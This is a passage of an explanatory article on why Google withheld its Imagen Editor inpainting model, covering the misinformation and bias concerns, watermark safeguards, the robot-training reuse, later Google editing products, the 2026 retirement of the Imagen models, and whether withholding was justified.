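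The second risk is convincing misinformation. The paper gives the example of someone editing a picture of a political figure to include a controlled substance. Text-to-image models can also produce fake pictures of politicians, so the paper overstates its case when it calls this risk specific to inpainting. But an edited photograph is harder to expose because only the masked area is false. The face, the clothes and the room are real and will match other photographs from the same event.

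As precautions in its experiments, the team put a distinctive watermark on every generated image and avoided generating photorealistic human faces. The restriction on faces makes it harder to paint a real person into a scene, but it does little about the paper's own example, because the politician's face is already in the photograph and the model only has to paint an object.

Wang and colleagues also recommend three further measures:

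- hidden watermarks, which software can detect but viewers can't see
- removing duplicates from the training data, which makes a model less likely to reproduce a training picture
- guardrails that stop a model from generating recognizable likenesses of people

In discussing duplicates, the Imagen Editor paper links to OpenAI's account of how it prepared the training data for DALL-E 2. So Google's researchers knew that a competitor had released a similar model with safeguards. None of the five measures is aimed at social bias.

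### Google had already withheld Imagen

Google gave much fuller reasons in May 2022, when it decided not to release code or a public demo of the original Imagen. Saharia and colleagues name harassment and misinformation as possible misuses, but they write more about the training data. Part of it came from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The researchers say this finding was part of why they judged Imagen unsuitable for public use.

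Saharia and colleagues also mention small internal assessments in which Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting different professions. They don't publish figures for either tendency.

Imagen's developers do publish figures for another weakness, the realism of people. Raters who saw an Imagen picture next to a real photograph chose Imagen's as the more realistic 39.5% of the time overall, and 43.9% when the captions didn't involve people. A score of 50% would mean raters couldn't tell the difference.

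Google left open the possibility of releasing the model later. Google Research's *Imagen*, the project's web page, rules out public use "without further safeguards in place". Saharia and colleagues also planned to look for a way to share the model that balanced the value of outside audits against the risks of unrestricted access.

Much of this reasoning probably carried over to Imagen Editor, because it is a modified version of Imagen. Sarah Laszlo, one of the people Saharia and colleagues thank for help with responsible-AI practices, also co-authored the Imagen Editor paper.

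But the reasons don't all apply equally to an editor. The user's photograph often already contains people, so Imagen's difficulty generating them matters less and the risk of misinformation matters more.

### Repainting pictures for robots

Google continued to use Imagen Editor in its own research, including the robot-training project ROSIE. In *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) wanted to teach robots new tasks without recording new demonstrations, which are slow to collect. Their existing set of about 130,000 had taken 13 robots 17 months.

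In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to put drink cans in a sink, but they had no recordings of that task. They took 779 recordings of a robot putting a can in an open drawer. In each frame, a program masked the drawer but not the robot's arm or the can. Imagen Editor then painted a metal sink over the drawer. The recorded arm movements stayed the same, so each recording now showed a robot putting a can in a sink.

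Yu and colleagues tested the result in a real kitchen. The robot's original control program never succeeded. After further training on a mix of original and repainted recordings, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials (4 of 5 with Coke cans and 2 of 5 with Pepsi cans). With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Still, if the original program also had ten trials, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

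The benefit varied by task. For picking up cans against unfamiliar backgrounds, such as a patterned tablecloth, success rose from 33% to 71% over 80 trials. For picking up a can with other cans nearby, it rose only from 33% to 37% over 27 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues describe ROSIE as using "off-the-shelf" image models, although researchers outside Google couldn't obtain Imagen Editor. They say the method would work with other inpainting models, so outsiders could try the idea but not repeat the experiment exactly. Adding a fake sink to a robot's training data doesn't deceive anyone, so this use doesn't conflict with Google's worry about misinformation.

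### Mask-based editing becomes a Google product

Google was already preparing to sell image editing when it announced that it would not release Imagen Editor. In May 2023, a month before the blog post, it presented a version of Imagen for Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. According to VentureBeat's *Google releases new generative AI products and features for Google Cloud* (2023), customers would be able to "generate and edit" images with it.

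Google Cloud announced on 9 April 2024 that inpainting was generally available in Imagen 2 (Vahdat, 2024, *Google Cloud announces updates to Gemini, Imagen, Gemma and MLOps*). Customers could remove objects, add new ones or extend a picture past its borders.

Customers needed Google's approval to use mask-based editing even when it was "generally available". Google's documentation from the Imagen 2 period lists it as a restricted feature, which customers had to request through a form. The same list includes mask-based editing for an earlier version of Imagen, so some approved customers may have had it before April 2024.

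An editing model based on Imagen 3 followed on 10 December 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. It took the same three inputs as Imagen Editor. Google Cloud's *Insert objects into an image using inpaint* recommends a description such as "a cute corgi" over the single word "corgi". It also warns that a request for a yellow giraffe may produce a cartoonish result, because giraffes aren't naturally that colour. Unusual combinations like this had also been difficult for the models tested on EditBench.

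These products had safeguards that matched or went beyond the 2022 paper's recommendations. SynthID, a hidden watermark from Google DeepMind, became generally available on the same day as inpainting, and customers can use it to check whether a picture came from Imagen. Google Cloud also checks the prompt, the uploaded picture and the result for offensive material. This filter is less suited to catching misinformation, because a misleading edit doesn't have to look offensive.

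Neither Vahdat's announcement nor the editing instructions mention Imagen Editor. The products did the same job, but it isn't clear whether they used its weights or training method.

### Reimagine on the Pixel 9

In August 2024, Google brought this kind of editing to consumers with Reimagine, a feature of its Pixel 9 phones. The user selects part of a photo and types what should appear there. Anyone who bought the phone could use it without the approval that business customers had needed for mask-based editing.

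Journalists at The Verge tested it that month and added drug paraphernalia and what looked like corpses to ordinary photos. Google replied that it designs its tools to respect the intent of users' prompts, so they may produce offensive content when a user asks for it. It added that it has rules about what content it allows and keeps improving its guardrails against abuse.

The test came very close to the misuse that Wang and colleagues had described, and it showed that a widely sold Google product could make such edits 20 months after their warning. It didn't measure how often people used Reimagine to deceive anyone. Reimagine also has no known technical link to Imagen Editor, so the test is evidence about the risk of this kind of tool, not about the withheld model.

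Google's reply also didn't address the paper's main concern, because a hidden watermark mostly helps with pictures that mislead people, not ones that offend them. In February 2025, Google began adding SynthID to photos edited with Reimagine in Google Photos.

### The end of the Imagen line

Google discontinued Imagen in 2026. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* for 24 March list the Imagen generators and the Imagen 3 editing model as deprecated and advise customers to switch by 30 June. On 15 June, Google announced that the Imagen 4 models in its Gemini developer service would shut down on 17 August. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide for app developers, gives 17 August as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models across Google.

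One developer later reported that several Imagen models, including the editing model, returned "not found" errors in a new project (*Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404*). The errors fit the announced schedule, but they alone don't prove that the models had shut down for everyone, because Google blocks new access a month before it retires a model.

The replacements are Gemini image models, which Google calls Nano Banana. The latest, Nano Banana 2.1, came out on 6 October 2026. These models edit through conversation, which some customers considered a step backwards. In *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer whose app relied on users' masks complained that the recommended replacement didn't seem to accept a mask. Another developer planned to switch to FLUX Fill, another company's inpainting model, and considered editing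 by text alone less accurate.

The Gemini models keep the 2022 precaution of a hidden watermark but relax the one about people. According to Firebase, they always add a SynthID watermark, which developers can't turn off. They also allow images of people by default, whereas the Imagen Editor team had avoided photorealistic faces.

### Was it right to withhold the model?

The case for withholding Imagen Editor is that it could put false details into real photographs and lacked safeguards against this. In December 2022, the paper still listed hidden watermarks and guardrails on likenesses as things to add. Google also couldn't have recalled the model's weights once people had downloaded them. By the time Google made inpainting generally available to businesses 16 months later, it had a hidden watermark, filters and an approval process. Waiting may have given Google time to build these safeguards,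 but it never said that it was waiting for them, and turning research into a product would have taken time anyway.

One objection to withholding the model is that similar tools, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, were already public. Imagen Editor followed prompts better than either, but raters found its edits about as realistic as theirs. Realism matters a great deal to someone trying to deceive people, who can usually just retry a failed prompt.

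Suppose one model follows a prompt 55% of the time and a better one 67% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is 96% for the first model and 99% for the second. An advantage like Imagen Editor's helps an honest user get a good result quickly, but it adds little to what a patient forger can do. This considerably weakens the misinformation argument for withholding the model, at least as a hosted service with filters. It weakens the argument for withholding the weights less, since a developer who has them can also remove the safeguards or train the model further.

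Withholding the model also prevented outsiders from reproducing its EditBench result or measuring its social biases, which EditBench doesn't cover. Google's concern about bias is plausible given what Saharia and colleagues found in Imagen, but no public evidence shows how serious the problem was in Imagen Editor.

Google could have answered much of this objection without publishing the weights, for example by letting selected researchers submit pictures, masks and prompts to a model on its own servers. Saharia and colleagues had recognized the value of outside audits a year before the blog post, but Wang and colleagues announced no such arrangement.

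The knowledge behind the model was also hard to contain. The paper describes the method, and Chitwan Saharia, William Chan and Mohammad Norouzi, who co-wrote it, went on to co-found the start-up Ideogram, which launched a public image generator in August 2023, about two months after Google said it would not release Imagen Editor. This suggests that keeping one model private could do little to slow the spread of image generation, though it doesn't mean that the three disagreed with Google's decision or that Ideogram used Imagen Editor's method.

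Google may have had a commercial motive, since it was preparing to sell image editing at the same time. A free release would have helped competitors and given customers less reason to pay. But a company worried about misuse might also prefer a paid service, where it can filter requests and refuse customers. Neither the timing nor Google's one-sentence statement helps to decide between these explanations.
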